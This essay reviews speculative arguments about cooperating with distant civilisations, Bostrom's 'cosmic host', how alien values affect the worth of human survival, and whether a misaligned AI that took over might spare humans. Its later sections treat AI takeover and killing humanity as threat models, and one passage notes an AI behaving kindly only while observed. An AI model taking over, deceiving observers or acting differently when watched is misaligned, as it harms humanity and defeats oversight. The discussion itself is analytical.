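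A superintelligence that could predict aliens accurately might have less reason to cooperate with them than we do. Oesterheld proposes following the policy one would have chosen before learning the facts. But this means committing while still ignorant, which is also why commitment races are dangerous.

### Guessing what strangers want

We and other civilisations would have to guess each other's values. If their help benefited us only 40% of the time, a benefit of 5 would be worth 2 on average, and the threshold for *r* would rise from 0.2 to 0.5. Oesterheld argues that evolution gives some evidence about alien values, and that most value systems probably count suffering, war and extinction as bad. The Babyeaters in Yudkowsky's story illustrate how there could be exceptions.

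It is also unclear what counts as cooperating, since real civilisations don't face identical choices. One might be designing an AI while another decides how to use a galaxy. Nguyen and Aldred know of unpublished work which concludes that this makes the idea irrelevant. They reply that civilisations in very different situations could all make the same general commitment to benefit others who cooperate in this way. That seems possible, but a general commitment is easy to make. Our choice would have to be evidence that others keep theirs even when it means giving up something they value.

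### Infinite populations

The argument depends on the universe being large, but an infinite universe creates a problem for it. If infinitely many civilisations choose as we do, the total gain is infinite whether they share or keep, so by standard arithmetic a world where each gains $30 is no better than one where each gains $21.

Nguyen and Aldred reply that infinite worlds cause problems for everyone who tries to add up value. One proposed solution compares totals within a region as the region grows. If every million agents get more from sharing than from keeping, sharing produces the higher total however large the region becomes. They admit that no existing solution is fully satisfactory.

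Infinity seems a bigger problem for evidential reasoning than for causal reasoning, though. A person can causally affect only a finite region, so a causal decision theorist can compare two acts by the finite difference between their effects. Someone who also counts the choices of infinitely many similar agents has to compare infinite differences. Oesterheld isn't sure whether this makes the problem harder or is a step towards solving it, but he expects that any solution will preserve most of the conclusions people have reached for finite worlds.

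## Bostrom's argument that cosmic norms may bind us

If civilisations that never meet can still cooperate, the most powerful of them might end up following the same rules. Bostrom argues that such rules may well exist, that people on Earth would have both moral and selfish reasons to respect them, and that this bears on what kind of superintelligence people build and how soon. His paper is an unfinished draft of short claims, many of which he offers only as possibilities.

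He calls the rule-makers the "cosmic host", meaning any entity or group whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale, which includes other universes if there are any. The host could consist of civilisations that span galaxies, superintelligent AIs, a god, or whoever is running our world as a computer simulation.

### Why a host probably exists

Bostrom thinks there is probably a cosmic host because there are several ways for one to exist. If space is infinite and much the same everywhere, it contains infinitely many civilisations, including extremely advanced ones. Some theories of the universe's first moments also predict a vast number of other universes. But Bostrom thinks aliens are far from certain, and arguably not even likely, in the part of the universe we can see. Anyone who accepts SIA, the rule that your own existence is evidence for a cosmos with many observers,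 has a further reason to expect other civilisations.

We might also live in a simulation. If advanced civilisations run huge numbers of simulations of people like us, most people with experiences like ours are inside one, and whoever runs it counts as a host. The many-worlds interpretation of quantum physics, on which every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality, could strengthen this argument. Suppose a quantum coin toss determines whether a simulator arises, and a simulator would run a thousand copies of our history. If only one outcome happens, the chance that we are in a simulation is about 50%, leaving SIA aside. If both happen, each with half the weight, the simulated histories outweigh the real ones by 500 to 1, and the chance is 99.8%.

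Some religions describe a god who would fit the definition. *God, the Cosmic Host, and AI Creation* (2024) treats Bostrom's paper as new evidence that it is incoherent to trust in a superhuman future for humanity while doubting that superhuman intelligence already exists. But a civilisation in another galaxy could be far more intelligent than humans without having created our world, so the argument for a host gives little support to any particular religion.

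A superintelligence that people build could also one day join or become a cosmic host. This possibility adds little support to Bostrom's argument, because the AI's preferences would depend on the goals people gave it, so people can't use those preferences to decide which goals to give it.

If each of these four possibilities had a 30% chance and they were independent, there would be a 76% chance that at least one is real. But the hosts would have little in common. A simulator could stop our world tomorrow, while civilisations beyond the affectable universe can never affect us. According to *ECL-pilled models write constitutions for ASI*, a language model discussing Bostrom's paper objected that deferring to simulators and deferring to aliens would need entirely different frameworks. So even if we were fairly sure that some host exists, we would know little about what it wants.

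### Influence without control

The host may not control every region. If intelligent life is rare, some places will be out of reach of all its members. A simulator or a god could intervene anywhere but might choose not to. Bostrom compares this to parents who hope their child will take over the family farm. They could legally inject the child with a serum that guaranteed it, but they choose not to out of respect for the child's autonomy.

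The host might care about places it doesn't control because it cares how their inhabitants fare. Alternatively, one member might want people on Earth to behave in a certain way because another member predicts this and adjusts its own behaviour accordingly.

The host would influence such places through the regions it does control. Suppose people on Earth care about suffering everywhere, and a civilisation they will never meet could prevent a great deal of it. That civilisation could adopt a policy of preventing it only if it predicts that civilisations like ours respect certain norms. If people here work out that such a policy is likely, they have a reason to follow those norms. This is acausal trade, so causal decision theory gives people no reason to take part. Threats would work the same way, with the civilisation adopting a policy of creating suffering whenever it predicts disobedience.

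Other kinds of influence don't depend on decision theory. Earth's descendants might one day enter a region that the host controls. A simulator or a god might begin to intervene, as in religions where God decides what happens to people's souls after death. The host, simulator or god could then respond to what people do now.

### How the host's members could agree

A host with many members could range from warring powers to a single united power. Its members might agree because they have become alike. For example, advanced societies with AI advisers and the ability to redesign themselves could settle on the same values. Bostrom points out that even misaligned AIs might, for all anyone knows, mostly depart from their intended values in similar ways.

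Members with different values could still develop norms by dealing with each other where they can meet and predicting each other where they can't. In *Base Camp for Mt. Ethics*, an earlier draft about the nature of morality, Bostrom (2022) adds that a civilisation might care about what others would think of it. Others can disapprove of a kind of act even if they don't learn of each instance. Enemies may also want rules. For example, two countries at war might both wish for an arbitrator strong enough to make them stop.

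### Why people would have reason to comply

A prudential reason is one that comes from your own interests. Bostrom illustrates the prudential reason to respect cosmic norms with a worker whose junior manager answers to a senior manager. The worker never deals with the senior manager directly but should still pay attention to what she wants, because it affects how the junior manager will react. The prudential reason applies only while the host can affect something people care about.

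Bostrom also gives three possible moral grounds for complying. On the constitutive view, cosmic norms are part of what morality is. *Base Camp for Mt. Ethics* treats a society's moral norms as the rules its members would enforce after correcting their plain mistakes. If villagers condemn a man for poisoning a well that is clean, he has broken no norm. Correct English similarly depends on how people speak, leaving out their slips. Communities can contain smaller ones with their own norms, as humanity contains professions, and the host's norms would be at the top of this hierarchy. They might also match its members' ideals more closely than our norms match ours, because superintelligent members may have had plenty of time to correct their mistakes.

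On the derivative view, ordinary moral duties give people reason to respect cosmic norms, even though the norms are not themselves moral truths. Suppose you share a sleeping compartment on a train with several people who want the window open. You may have a duty to leave it open even if you are strong enough to keep it closed. Bostrom also mentions immigrants, who may have a duty to obey a law they think mildly harmful, even when nobody would catch them breaking it. The harm being mild matters, because few people would accept a duty to obey a monstrous law.

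The epistemic view applies if moral truths don't depend on what anyone wants or agrees to. The host's members would probably know those truths better than humans, since they know more about nearly everything else. A civilisation could ask what minds with a different history would conclude, much as someone in a quarrel can get a fairer view by imagining what a disinterested observer would think. It could also leave resources unused until it knows more. The weak point is that the host's norms reflect what its members want or have agreed to, which may differ from what they believe is right, just as humans often act against their own moral beliefs.

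The constitutive and epistemic views rest on opposite assumptions about whether morality depends on norms. Bostrom doesn't need both to be true, and someone unsure which is right could give some weight to each.

He also suggests that people may be more willing to comply while they don't know how their civilisation compares with others. They are like someone who cuts a cake without knowing which slice she will get, and so has a selfish reason to cut it fairly. Their better-informed descendants might find that they could gain by ignoring the norms, so what people decide now may matter to the host even if they plan to leave most decisions to those descendants.

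### The good cosmic citizen

Bostrom concludes that people should build superintelligence to be a "good cosmic citizen", much as parents try to raise children who respect their community's norms. Such an AI would cooperate widely and contribute to the common good. The norms might still let it use some resources for its own purposes and have some say in what they should be.

Cosmic norms would determine how much say each civilisation gets. Bostrom lists several voting rules, including one vote per person, one per civilisation and one per joule of available energy. With one vote per civilisation, Earth would count as much as an empire of 30 million galaxies, but with one per joule it would count for almost nothing. He argues that people shouldn't insist on the rule they find fairest regardless of what the cosmic host has settled on.

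If the host's members were fighting, a good citizen might try to broker peace, though Bostrom warns that clumsy meddling can do harm. He thinks a newcomer should be humble, and that trying to get the most out of every situation might be wrong. He also writes that "game theory may be morally suspect", which is in tension with his use of game theory to explain how distant members could coordinate.

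### Whether the host would want superintelligence soon

People know little about any cosmic norms, mostly do not want to follow them and can affect almost nothing beyond Earth. A superintelligence could work out the norms and put them into practice across a much larger region, so Bostrom thinks the host may want people to build one. An AI fully aligned with the host would even shut itself down if it concluded that the host would prefer it not to exist, which limits the harm it could do by the host's standards. A less obedient but cooperative AI could still be a useful trading partner, though a quarrelsome one might be unwelcome.

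The host might also care about when superintelligence arrives. Bostrom considers the passing of time, the chance that people never build superintelligence, and the character of whatever they do build.

The lost time itself seems to matter least. On Ord's figures, a year's delay loses about one part in five billion of the affectable universe. If that year also added a one in a million chance of never building superintelligence, the expected loss from that risk would be 5,000 times as large. A delay of decades could matter to a host that cares about individuals alive today, since about 60 million people die each year. But many digital minds might also live during a delay. If their number doubles every year, as many would live in one extra year as in all the years before it. In a simulation, the effect of a delay on the computation needed depends on whether the program stops at a fixed date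 or when superintelligence arrives.

Bostrom takes the risk of never building superintelligence more seriously. Advances in weapons could cause human extinction, and AI tools for censorship and surveillance could help a regime make its control permanent. He compares two six-month pauses. In one, a developer with a year's lead over its rivals stops to check its safety mechanisms. In the other, campaigners persuade world leaders to ban all work on advanced AI. The first pause limits itself, because rivals would eventually overtake the developer. The ban seems more dangerous to him, because opinion could harden and the agencies enforcing it could grow more powerful. He accepts that racing could also prevent superintelligence forever if it led to a destructive war.

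Bostrom is least sure how timing would affect the AI's character. More time might let researchers work out how to give an AI the goals they intend. But an AI built sooner would have less spare computing power to exploit, so its early growth might be less explosive and easier to manage.

It is also unclear whether the host would want people to succeed in giving the AI human goals. Those goals seem fairly "resource-satiable", meaning that a modest share of resources largely fulfils them. For example, Bostrom thinks people would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1% chance of 100 galaxies. Misaligned AIs might want everything, which would make them worse neighbours. But if the host consists mostly of misaligned AIs that share one goal, it might welcome another AI with that goal. That would depend on what the goal refers to, because an AI that wants high reward for itself would not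 help others that each want high reward for themselves.

Bostrom concludes only that the host would probably dislike delays that significantly raise the risk of never building superintelligence, other things being equal, which in practice they rarely would be. Suppose that going ahead now gives a 90% chance of ever building superintelligence and a 50% chance that, once built, it respects the norms. If waiting changed these to 88% and 55%, the chance of building a superintelligence that respects the norms would rise from 45% to 48%, and the chance of building one that doesn't would fall from 45% to 40%. So even someone who fully accepts the argument could favour a pause.

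### A ladder of assumptions

*What can we say about the cosmic host*, a critique posted in March 2026, finds a ladder of assumptions under Bostrom's argument:

1. Some form of rationality is a useful guide to how superintelligences and aliens behave.
2. At least some of them can coordinate on a large scale, perhaps without contact.
3. They have stable preferences about the cosmos as a whole.
4. Some of those preferences give us moral or prudential reasons to act.
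5. A superintelligence could discover what the preferences are.

If each assumption had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true would be 33%. At 50% each, it would be 3%. The argument would not need the second assumption if the host had only one member, such as a god.

The critique also separates norms from domination. A norm is a standard that several parties understand and expect each other to follow, and it lasts because they enforce it on each other or all hold back. Two equal powers that both stay behind a border are following a norm. Domination is when a rule exists only because a stronger party can impose it with almost no effort or risk. A planet that obeys a fleet overhead may be prudent to give in, but giving in doesn't create a duty to obey.

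Norms between civilisations could form by three routes:

| Route | How a norm would form | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Contact | Civilisations meet, deal with each other and come to expect restraint | One side is so strong that it can dictate terms, or neither can make believable commitments |
| Influence | Civilisations set policies that shape what others do outside their own territory | Conquest takes fewer resources than influence, or promises carry no weight |
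| Correlation | Civilisations that can't communicate reason alike and settle on the same policies | They reason too differently or use incompatible decision theories |

Contact is the most familiar route, but its norms might cover only conduct near a border, where each side can check what the other does. These norms would affect Earth's descendants only once contact occurred, which may be hundreds of millions of years away. Influence could reach further, but it requires people to know or guess what others want. Correlation is the most speculative route, but it is the only one that could produce norms among civilisations that can never exchange signals, so Bostrom's claim that distant aliens already give people reasons to act depends heavily on it. Simulators and gods avoid this problem because they could act on our world directly.

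Many advanced civilisations might not belong to the host. Some might stay at home, and others might refuse on principle to interfere. Dormant civilisations could wake up and reject what the rest had agreed while they slept. If the host's members were a small minority, their agreements would, according to the critique, have less claim to bind anyone else. Humans could also be so early that there is no host yet to defer to.

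### Whether anyone could know the norms

Bostrom argues that people can follow cosmic norms they have never seen, because they can make reasonable guesses about them. He thinks the norms probably require people not to harm things the host is likely to value, to cooperate where everyone gains, to help maintain the cosmic order, and to stay modest and willing to learn. He suggests they might even reduce to something as simple as "loving kindness".

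*Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* offers a more systematic way to guess at cosmic norms. It builds on Thomas Schelling's work on how people coordinate without talking. For instance, two friends who lose each other in a city may both go to its most famous landmark. In the moral version, a very diverse population of intelligent beings all try to give the same answer to a moral question, using only the question itself and what they know about the pressures that shape successful civilisations. If they would converge on an answer, that answer is a reasonable guess at a cosmic norm.

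The result depends on which beings are included in the population. A reader commenting on *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* points out that humans and aliens may each define success as being a civilisation like their own. If the beings with the most resources are given the most weight, a single AI that has consumed its home planet may determine the result.

A superintelligence could make better guesses, but reasoning alone might not tell it whether a host exists. An AI that defers to the host could also be manipulated by anyone who convinced it that they spoke for the host. The best reply to this objection is to keep the demands small. Bostrom says that one good reason to rescue a bumblebee that strays into your house is to cooperate with "the great unknown", but he doesn't think this obliges anyone to devote their life to saving insects. If the norms don't exist, we will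 have lost little by being kind and restrained. But many people already believe in kindness and restraint, so guesses about cosmic norms add little to ordinary morality except a reason to claim less of the universe.

### Whether alien minds would converge

Norms shared by many civilisations seem to require minds that are at least somewhat alike. The astronomer Charles Lineweaver argues that evolution doesn't tend towards human-like intelligence. Dolphins and octopuses are intelligent, but neither has developed radio technology. Aliens could be well adapted to their own worlds and have nothing like our moral concepts. Even the common claim that all intelligent agents will seek resources and power may be too strong. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow modelled agents with randomly chosen preferences and found only weak tendencies of this kind.

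Norms don't require complete agreement, though. Drivers going to different places all keep to the same side of the road. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* illustrates how valuable a partial overlap in values could be. In its example, people who spend their resources on things that only they value get 1 unit of value each. If they all agree to fund something that everyone values, each gets 1,000. Civilisations, like the people in the example, could gain in this way if they shared some values. Minds with no values in common would gain nothing from such a deal, and nobody knows how many alien minds would share any of ours.

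### Obeying the strong

Bostrom considers the objection that his view turns might into right, since powerful members would probably have the most influence over the host's norms. He replies that norms often protect the weak even when the strong had more say in making them. A ruling faction may have needed popular support, for instance, or some of the powerful may have cared about others. He also argues that the word "wrong" in our language may refer permanently to what our own norms pick out. If so, people in a society with the norm "might makes right" could state that norm truthfully in their own language without making cruelty permissible in ours.

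This second reply creates a problem for the constitutive view. If our own norms fix what "wrong" means, it isn't clear why the host's norms could change that meaning. Suppose the host consisted of Yudkowsky's Babyeaters, who think it right to eat their own conscious children. Few people would conclude that humans should do the same.

The derivative view has a better answer because it doesn't rely on the host's strength. On this view, people have a reason to consider the host's wishes when complying does no serious harm, just as you have a reason to leave a train window open when the other passengers ask you to. They have no reason to obey a cruel host, except perhaps fear.

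### Hosts that want opposite things

For every possible host that rewards some act, one can imagine another that punishes it. If nobody knows which host is real, the reasons for and against the act might cancel out. Critics make the same objection to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite.

They cancel exactly only if the opposite hosts are equally likely. Let *p* be the chance that following a supposed norm brings a benefit *B*, *q* the chance that it brings an equally large loss, and *c* what it costs to follow. Complying is worthwhile when

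(*p* − *q*)*B* > *c*

With *p* = 3% and *q* = 2%, the benefit must be more than 100 times the cost. A host that wants cooperation seems more likely than one that wants betrayal, because a group that punished cooperation would struggle to stay together. Bostrom's best reply is that hosts with very different values could all welcome a superintelligence that respects their wishes, since it would find out their wishes before acting on them.

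That works for an AI that is already aligned with the host, but nobody knows how to build one. It also works less well for more specific guesses. A host made up of misaligned AIs and a host that prefers modest neighbours might want opposite things from AI developers today, and people have no good way to estimate *p* and *q* for either. Bostrom asks for only "some investment" in case cosmic cooperation works. The inequality supports measures that require few resources, but not risking human survival to please a host that may not exist.

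## How alien values change what human survival is worth

If humanity dies out and expanding civilisations are common, some of them would eventually settle the space that humanity's descendants could have reached. What they did with it could make up for part of the loss, or make it worse. People who worry about human extinction usually assume that nobody else would ever use that space.

### What survival adds

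Take the region that Earth's descendants would settle if they expanded, and count their use of it as worth 1. Let *a* be the share of that region that aliens would otherwise take, and *v* the value of their use of it relative to ours. Without us, the region would be worth *a* × *v*, so human survival adds only

1 − *a* × *v*

If aliens would take 90% of the region and do half as well with it as we would, survival is worth 0.55. If they would do just as well, it is worth 0.1. If their use of the region would be worse than leaving it empty, *v* is negative and survival is worth more than 1, because it also keeps them out. With *v* = −0.5, survival is worth 1.45.

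This simplifies a formula from Finnveden's *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox* (2019), which also includes the size of the region and the chance of surviving long enough to settle it. The simple version leaves out the people an extinction would kill. It also assumes that two civilisations don't affect each other's value, although trade would make survival worth more and war would make it worth less.

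### Extinction compared with misaligned AI

A pandemic that killed everyone would leave the region open to aliens. A misaligned AI that killed everyone and then expanded would take the region itself and keep them out. If *m* is the value of the AI's own use of the space, the AI is worse than extinction by

*a* × *v* − *m*

With *a* = 0.9, *v* = 0.5 and *m* = 0.05, the difference is 0.40. Without aliens, the AI would be the lesser disaster, because its use of the region is worth 0.05 and an empty region is worth nothing. The same would be true if the aliens were bad enough to make *v* negative.

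All this assumes that the AI would expand about as far as our descendants would have. An AI that killed everyone and stayed on Earth would leave distant space open to aliens, as would a pandemic that killed everyone or a permanent dictatorship that banned space travel.

### How much of our space aliens would take

Finnveden estimated *a* from two pieces of evidence about how often planets produce civilisations that spread between galaxies. First, no such civilisation has reached us, though he calculates that about 17 quadrillion planets formed early enough and near enough for one to have done so. Second, we exist, which under SIA favours a universe with many civilisations. Together, these suggest that roughly one planet in 26 quadrillion produces an expanding civilisation.

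He then simulated expansion at 80% of light speed until about 60 billion years after the Big Bang. At that rate of one planet in 26 quadrillion, ships from Earth arrive first in only 0.5% of the space they can reach, and aliens would otherwise have taken nearly all of that. But the true rate could be lower, and lower rates count for more because they would leave more space for Earth's descendants. Averaged over the possible rates, Earth's descendants get 5% of the reachable universe, and aliens would otherwise have taken 64% of that 5%. This share ranged from about 50% to 80% in the other scenarios he tried, and he gave a wider range of 30% to 95% in a reply to a reader.

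Finnveden's argument doesn't rely on SIA. For a total utilitarian, evidential decision theory and some related theories lead to the same decisions as SIA would, because a universe with more civilisations also contains more exact copies of you making the same choice.

Maxime Riché, in *Other Civilizations Would Recover 84+% of Our Cosmic Resources* (2025), derived a higher estimate of *a* from the graphs in Cook's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*. He also estimated upper limits for people who count only what they themselves cause and so ignore their copies:

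| Basis for *a* | *a* | Survival if *v* = 1 | Survival if *v* = 0.5 | Survival if *v* = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finnveden's model, ignoring copies | at most 0.01 | at least 0.99 | at least 0.995 | at most 1.01 |
| Cook's model, ignoring copies | at most 0.50 | at least 0.50 | at least 0.75 | at most 1.50 |
| Finnveden's model, counting copies | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.68 | 1.64 |
| Cook's model, counting copies | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.58 | 1.84 |

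The choice of decision theory or anthropic rule therefore matters far more than the choice of model. Suppose you reject SIA, ignore your copies and think there is an even chance that we are alone. If we are alone, our descendants get the whole reachable universe. If we aren't, suppose they get 5% of it, and aliens would take nine-tenths of that if we died out. Most of the space we can expect our descendants to settle then comes from the case where we are alone. Aliens would take only about 4% of the expected total if we died out, so survival keeps almost its full value.

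Another species from Earth might also settle the space. Riché points out that Earth should stay habitable for another one to two billion years, possibly long enough for a new technological species to evolve. In a passage quoted in Riché's *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* (2025), William MacAskill says one could reasonably put the chance of that at 90% if humans go extinct, and the chance that aliens would settle the solar systems we would have settled at 90% too. If the two were independent, the chance that nobody used those systems would be 1%. Ord replied that he thinks we are more likely to be alone in the affectable universe. A successor species would also need a habitable Earth, and a misaligned AI that caused human extinction might not leave one.

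Whoever came later would find fewer resources left, because stars burn out. Riché guesses that this would reduce his estimate from 84% to 79%.

### What aliens would do with it

Few people have tried to estimate *v*. Jim Buhler argues in *The (short) case for predicting what Aliens value* that this is a mistake. Several researchers have modelled how expanding aliens would spread, and he doesn't think predicting their values is harder. He also points to biologists and psychologists who already study how evolution might shape alien life, though not what aliens would consider good.

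Some decisions that depend on *v* can't wait until a superintelligence can predict *v*. For example, people have to decide now how much effort to put into preventing pandemics and nuclear war, because either could happen before anyone builds a superintelligence.

*v* depends only on the aliens that would take our space, so those that expand furthest count most. Suppose nine in ten expanding civilisations would use a region 80% as well as we would, while the tenth would use it only 10% as well but spreads twice as fast. The average *v* across civilisations is 0.73. But each fast-spreading civilisation can cover eight times the volume, so the average across alien-held galaxies is only 0.47. Hanson's model of settlers racing for empty space suggests that selection within each civilisation would also favour the groups that spend most on further expansion.

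This pressure wouldn't necessarily favour bad values. A civilisation that wanted to create as many happy lives as possible would have as much reason to expand as one that wanted to build useless machines, and both could expand first and pursue their final aims later. The same pressure would affect our descendants. If it made them and the aliens equally ruthless, the gap between them would shrink and *v* would move closer to 1.

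Riché thinks *v* may already be close to 1. He calls this the "Civ-Similarity Hypothesis" and defends it in *The Convergent Path to the Stars* by describing a series of contests that any expanding civilisation must have won. Life based on carbon and water probably produces such civilisations fastest. The next contests favour planets of a suitable size and stability, then species that live on land, hunt, live in groups and learn well from each other. Within the winning species, the regions, states and companies that grow fastest gain the most influence over advanced AI. Riché suggests that between ten and ten thousand people on Earth might largely determine what our civilisation does in space. Their counterparts elsewhere might be less alien than we expect if similar contests choose them.

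He also argues that we can barely predict what our own civilisation will do with the stars, let alone what alien civilisations will do. So he thinks we should expect both to produce about the same value, unless humans turn out to be very unusual in some way that matters.

The contests seem to select mainly for abilities, though. Two civilisations could both be good at cooperation and engineering but want completely different things. Many of Riché's examples also come from human history, so they may describe how humans reached their present position but not how other species reach theirs. He acknowledges that he doesn't review the arguments against his claim.

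Another weakness of the argument from ignorance is that people judge aliens by human standards. If a hundred civilisations each rated the futures of all hundred, each might rate its own highest, even if none was unusual. Each would then be right, by its own standards, to put *v* below 1. Finnveden similarly argues that if there are no moral facts independent of what anyone values, other humans are more likely than aliens to share your values. If there are such facts, aliens might discover them too, but they would also have to care about them.

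The evidence about human kindness is mixed. Brian Tomasik, quoted in *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations*, suggests that humans are probably more compassionate than a random species that might replace them. But he adds that we ask about compassion because we are a species that values it. DiGiovanni notes that people have extended moral concern from their own tribes to all humans and partly to animals, but have also committed genocides and built factory farms.

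The AI researcher Nate Soares thinks *v* is far below 1. He expects the best futures to come from humans with a superintelligence that shares their values. Humans who never built one would do much worse, a randomly chosen alien species worse still, and a misaligned AI worst of all. He guesses that each step down loses much of the value, but that an alien-run region would still be better than an empty one on average.

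Soares ranks aliens above misaligned AI because evolution shaped both them and us, so he expects their values to overlap with ours more than those of an AI trained to perform tasks. He also thinks aliens are more likely to be conscious, though he gives only one-in-three or one-in-four odds that many advanced species are. The overlap is also a risk, because aliens who care about the same things we do could do things we would find especially terrible. He stresses that all his numbers are rough guesses.

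If he is right that the steps are large, aliens change the value of human survival only slightly. With *v* = 0.01, *m* = 0.0001 and *a* = 0.9, survival is worth 0.99. A misaligned AI is worse than extinction by only about 0.009, because both outcomes lose almost all the value. Which of the two is worse matters much more if Riché is right.

Soares also guesses that a third of technologically advanced species destroy themselves with misaligned AI. Some of the arriving aliens might therefore be such AIs. If evolved aliens have a *v* of 0.5 and misaligned AIs have a *v* of 0.05, the average is 0.35, assuming each AI takes up as much space as each evolved civilisation. Human survival is then worth about 0.69 instead of 0.55.

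His ranking is less secure for AI trained on human writing. Such an AI could be misaligned and still keep more of what people value than a species that shares no history with us would. In that case *m* could be larger than *a* × *v*, making the AI the lesser disaster.

### How priorities shift

Suppose there is a 20% chance that humanity goes extinct before building advanced AI, a 40% chance that a misaligned AI takes over and expands, and a 40% chance that things go well. One project halves the chance of early extinction, and those who survive face the same even odds with AI as before. Another makes a misaligned AI 10 percentage points less likely and a good outcome 10 points more likely. A third leaves the chance of a misaligned AI unchanged, but makes it 10 points more likely that such an AI stays at home. The table shows how much each adds to the expected value of the region, as a percentage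 of its value if humans used it well, with *m* = 0.05:

| Project | No aliens | *a* = 0.9, *v* = 0.5 | *a* = 0.9, *v* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the chance of early extinction | +5.3 | +0.8 | −3.8 |
| Turn misaligned AI into a good outcome | +9.5 | +9.5 | +9.5 |
| Stop a misaligned AI from expanding | −0.5 | +4.0 | +8.5 |

Aliens don't change the value of the project that improves AI, because humans or their AI would occupy the region either way. They sharply reduce the value of preventing early extinction. In the last column, preventing extinction does harm, because the survivors have an even chance of building an AI that would waste the region and shut out aliens who would have used it well.

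The chances in this example are invented, and the table counts only the use of distant space. Preventing a pandemic or nuclear war would save billions of people, which is reason enough to do it. Riché accepts that such reasons would remain.

His "Existence Neutrality Hypothesis" combines two claims, that aliens would take most of our space and that they would use it about as well as we would. If both are true, people concerned with the very long run should mainly try to make any civilisation that leaves Earth a good one, and worry less about whether one leaves at all. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* reaches a related conclusion without relying on aliens. It argues that values or institutions could become permanent within our lifetimes, so improving them might do more good than preventing existential catastrophes.

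Riché also proposes the third project in the table as a "Plan B". Developers would give early AI systems an aversion to colonising space, which people could remove once they were able to correct the systems reliably. However, developers who failed to give an AI the right goals might also fail to give it a lasting aversion. The plan might still work if one narrow aversion is easier to instil than a full set of human values. But if Soares is right about *v*, success would do very little good, and if we are alone it would do slight harm.

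A reader commenting on *The (short) case for predicting what Aliens value* raises a problem for anyone who would leave the universe to other civilisations. A civilisation that sees an empty sky can't tell whether it is the first. If every such civilisation relied on the others to survive, fewer would survive, and the first might die out when no other existed to take its place. The reader concludes that each should act as if it were first. The problem is worse for people who accept a high *a* on evidential grounds. If their choices are evidence of what neighbouring civilisations choose, then neglecting extinction risk is evidence that those neighbours neglect it too, and so are less likely to be there to use the space.

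Finnveden expects that considering displaced aliens would only slightly affect how people who already care about the long-term future divide their efforts. He doesn't think it would change anyone's mind about whether to focus on that future.

### The same sum under different moral views

Impartiality between humans and aliens doesn't determine *v*. An impartial person can't value our descendants more just for being ours, but can still think that one civilisation would create more happiness or less cruelty than another. Soares considers his values cosmopolitan in this sense. He wants aliens to flourish, and would want our descendants to protect a weaker species from a stronger one even if neither species cared about us.

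Someone who cares only about humanity's own future should set *v* to zero, which makes survival worth 1 however many aliens there are. Many people probably hold a mix of this view and the impartial one. If 30% of the value of our future depends on its being human and the rest is impartial, survival is worth 0.3 + 0.7 × (1 − *a* × *v*). With *a* = 0.9 and *v* = 1, that is 0.37, compared with 0.1 on the fully impartial view.

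People concerned mainly with suffering need to compare how much humans and aliens would cause. Suppose our descendants would cause one unit of suffering in their region, and aliens would cause *u* units if they held all of it. Human expansion then adds 1 − *a* × *u* units. With *a* = 0.9, expansion reduces total suffering if aliens would cause more than about 1.1 times as much as we would. Tomasik's suggestion that humans are unusually compassionate supports expansion on this view. But he warns that minds modelled on ours might suffer in more of the ways we recognise, and that more competitors for the same space could lead to dangerous conflicts.

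On this view, an expanding AI that created nothing capable of suffering would leave the region better off than either humans or aliens would. An AI that created suffering minds for its own purposes could be worse than both. MacAskill similarly notes that a misaligned AI that promotes suffering is much worse than one that promotes something valueless. So someone who mainly wants to prevent suffering has reason to care what kind of misaligned AI people might build, even if they can't prevent one.

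If variety matters, human survival can add a lot of value even if aliens would otherwise take all our galaxies and use them just as well. Suppose the value of a civilisation grows with the square root of the number of galaxies it holds, because its later galaxies mostly repeat what it has already done. An alien civilisation with 100 galaxies would then be worth 10. If humans held 20 of those galaxies and the aliens 80, the two civilisations would together be worth about 13.4. The square root is only an illustration, and an extra civilisation would add less if the region already had many different ones. Soares, who holds a version of this view, thinks meeting aliens would probably make the future better by human standards, even though our descendants would end up with fewer stars.

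## Whether possible aliens would give an AI reason to spare humans

Some writers argue that a misaligned AI that took over the world might keep humans alive for its own purposes, because it couldn't be sure that it would never meet a stronger civilisation. The argument works even if aliens don't exist, as long as the AI can't rule them out.

An AI would have two main reasons to kill humans: they might switch it off or build a rival, and it could use the matter and energy of their planet. Turchin's *Message to Any Future AI* (2021) tries to dissuade it with about 40 arguments, several of which involve aliens. He wrote the text for the AI itself, which he expects to read everything people have written about AI as it tries to improve itself. Miller and colleagues (2023) drew on his text in *An appeal to AI superintelligence*. *Epistle to the Successors* reworks their appeal and suggests putting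 such arguments into the training data of future AI systems. Other posts on LessWrong have since developed these arguments for human readers.

### What the AI might gain

Sparing humans might earn an AI a good reputation. If an AI from Earth met a stronger one in 500 million years, the stronger AI would have to decide whether to trade with the newcomer or destroy it, and might judge it by how it had treated its makers. If the stronger AI were loyal to its own makers, it might even punish the newcomer for having killed humans.

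AIs might instead be able to read each other's code, in which case they wouldn't need this kind of evidence. Supporters reply that an AI that shows its code to a stranger also reveals its weaknesses, whereas it can safely show that it has kept humans alive.

Sparing humans may not be very good evidence that an AI is trustworthy, though. It takes so few resources that an AI planning to betray its partners would have just as much reason to do it. Turchin himself notes that an AI that is kind only because it might be observed will stop when nobody is watching. At most, an alien could conclude that an AI which killed its makers was unwilling to make even a small sacrifice.

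In one thought experiment, a "paperclip maximiser", a standard example of a misaligned AI, realises that anyone it doesn't care about has reason to fear it. It therefore rewrites its goals to give equal weight to paperclips, its programmers' wishes and human flourishing. This would protect humans much better than a show of kindness, but it would be a far bigger sacrifice for the AI and would help it only if others could check that the change was real.

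Humans might also be a useful source of knowledge. An AI that wanted to predict what alien AIs are like could study how a species comes to build one, and Turchin suggests it might simulate human history to do so. It could then trade its knowledge of humans to aliens. These uses give the AI a reason to keep people alive only if living people are more useful than a detailed record of them.

Another proposal is that an AI might spare humans as a reserve of different abilities. Biological minds result from a long series of evolutionary accidents, so an enemy might find an alliance of humans and machines harder to predict than an AI alone. But a superintelligence could presumably design varied minds itself, or use random numbers to become less predictable. An AI that didn't care about its own survival also wouldn't want allies.

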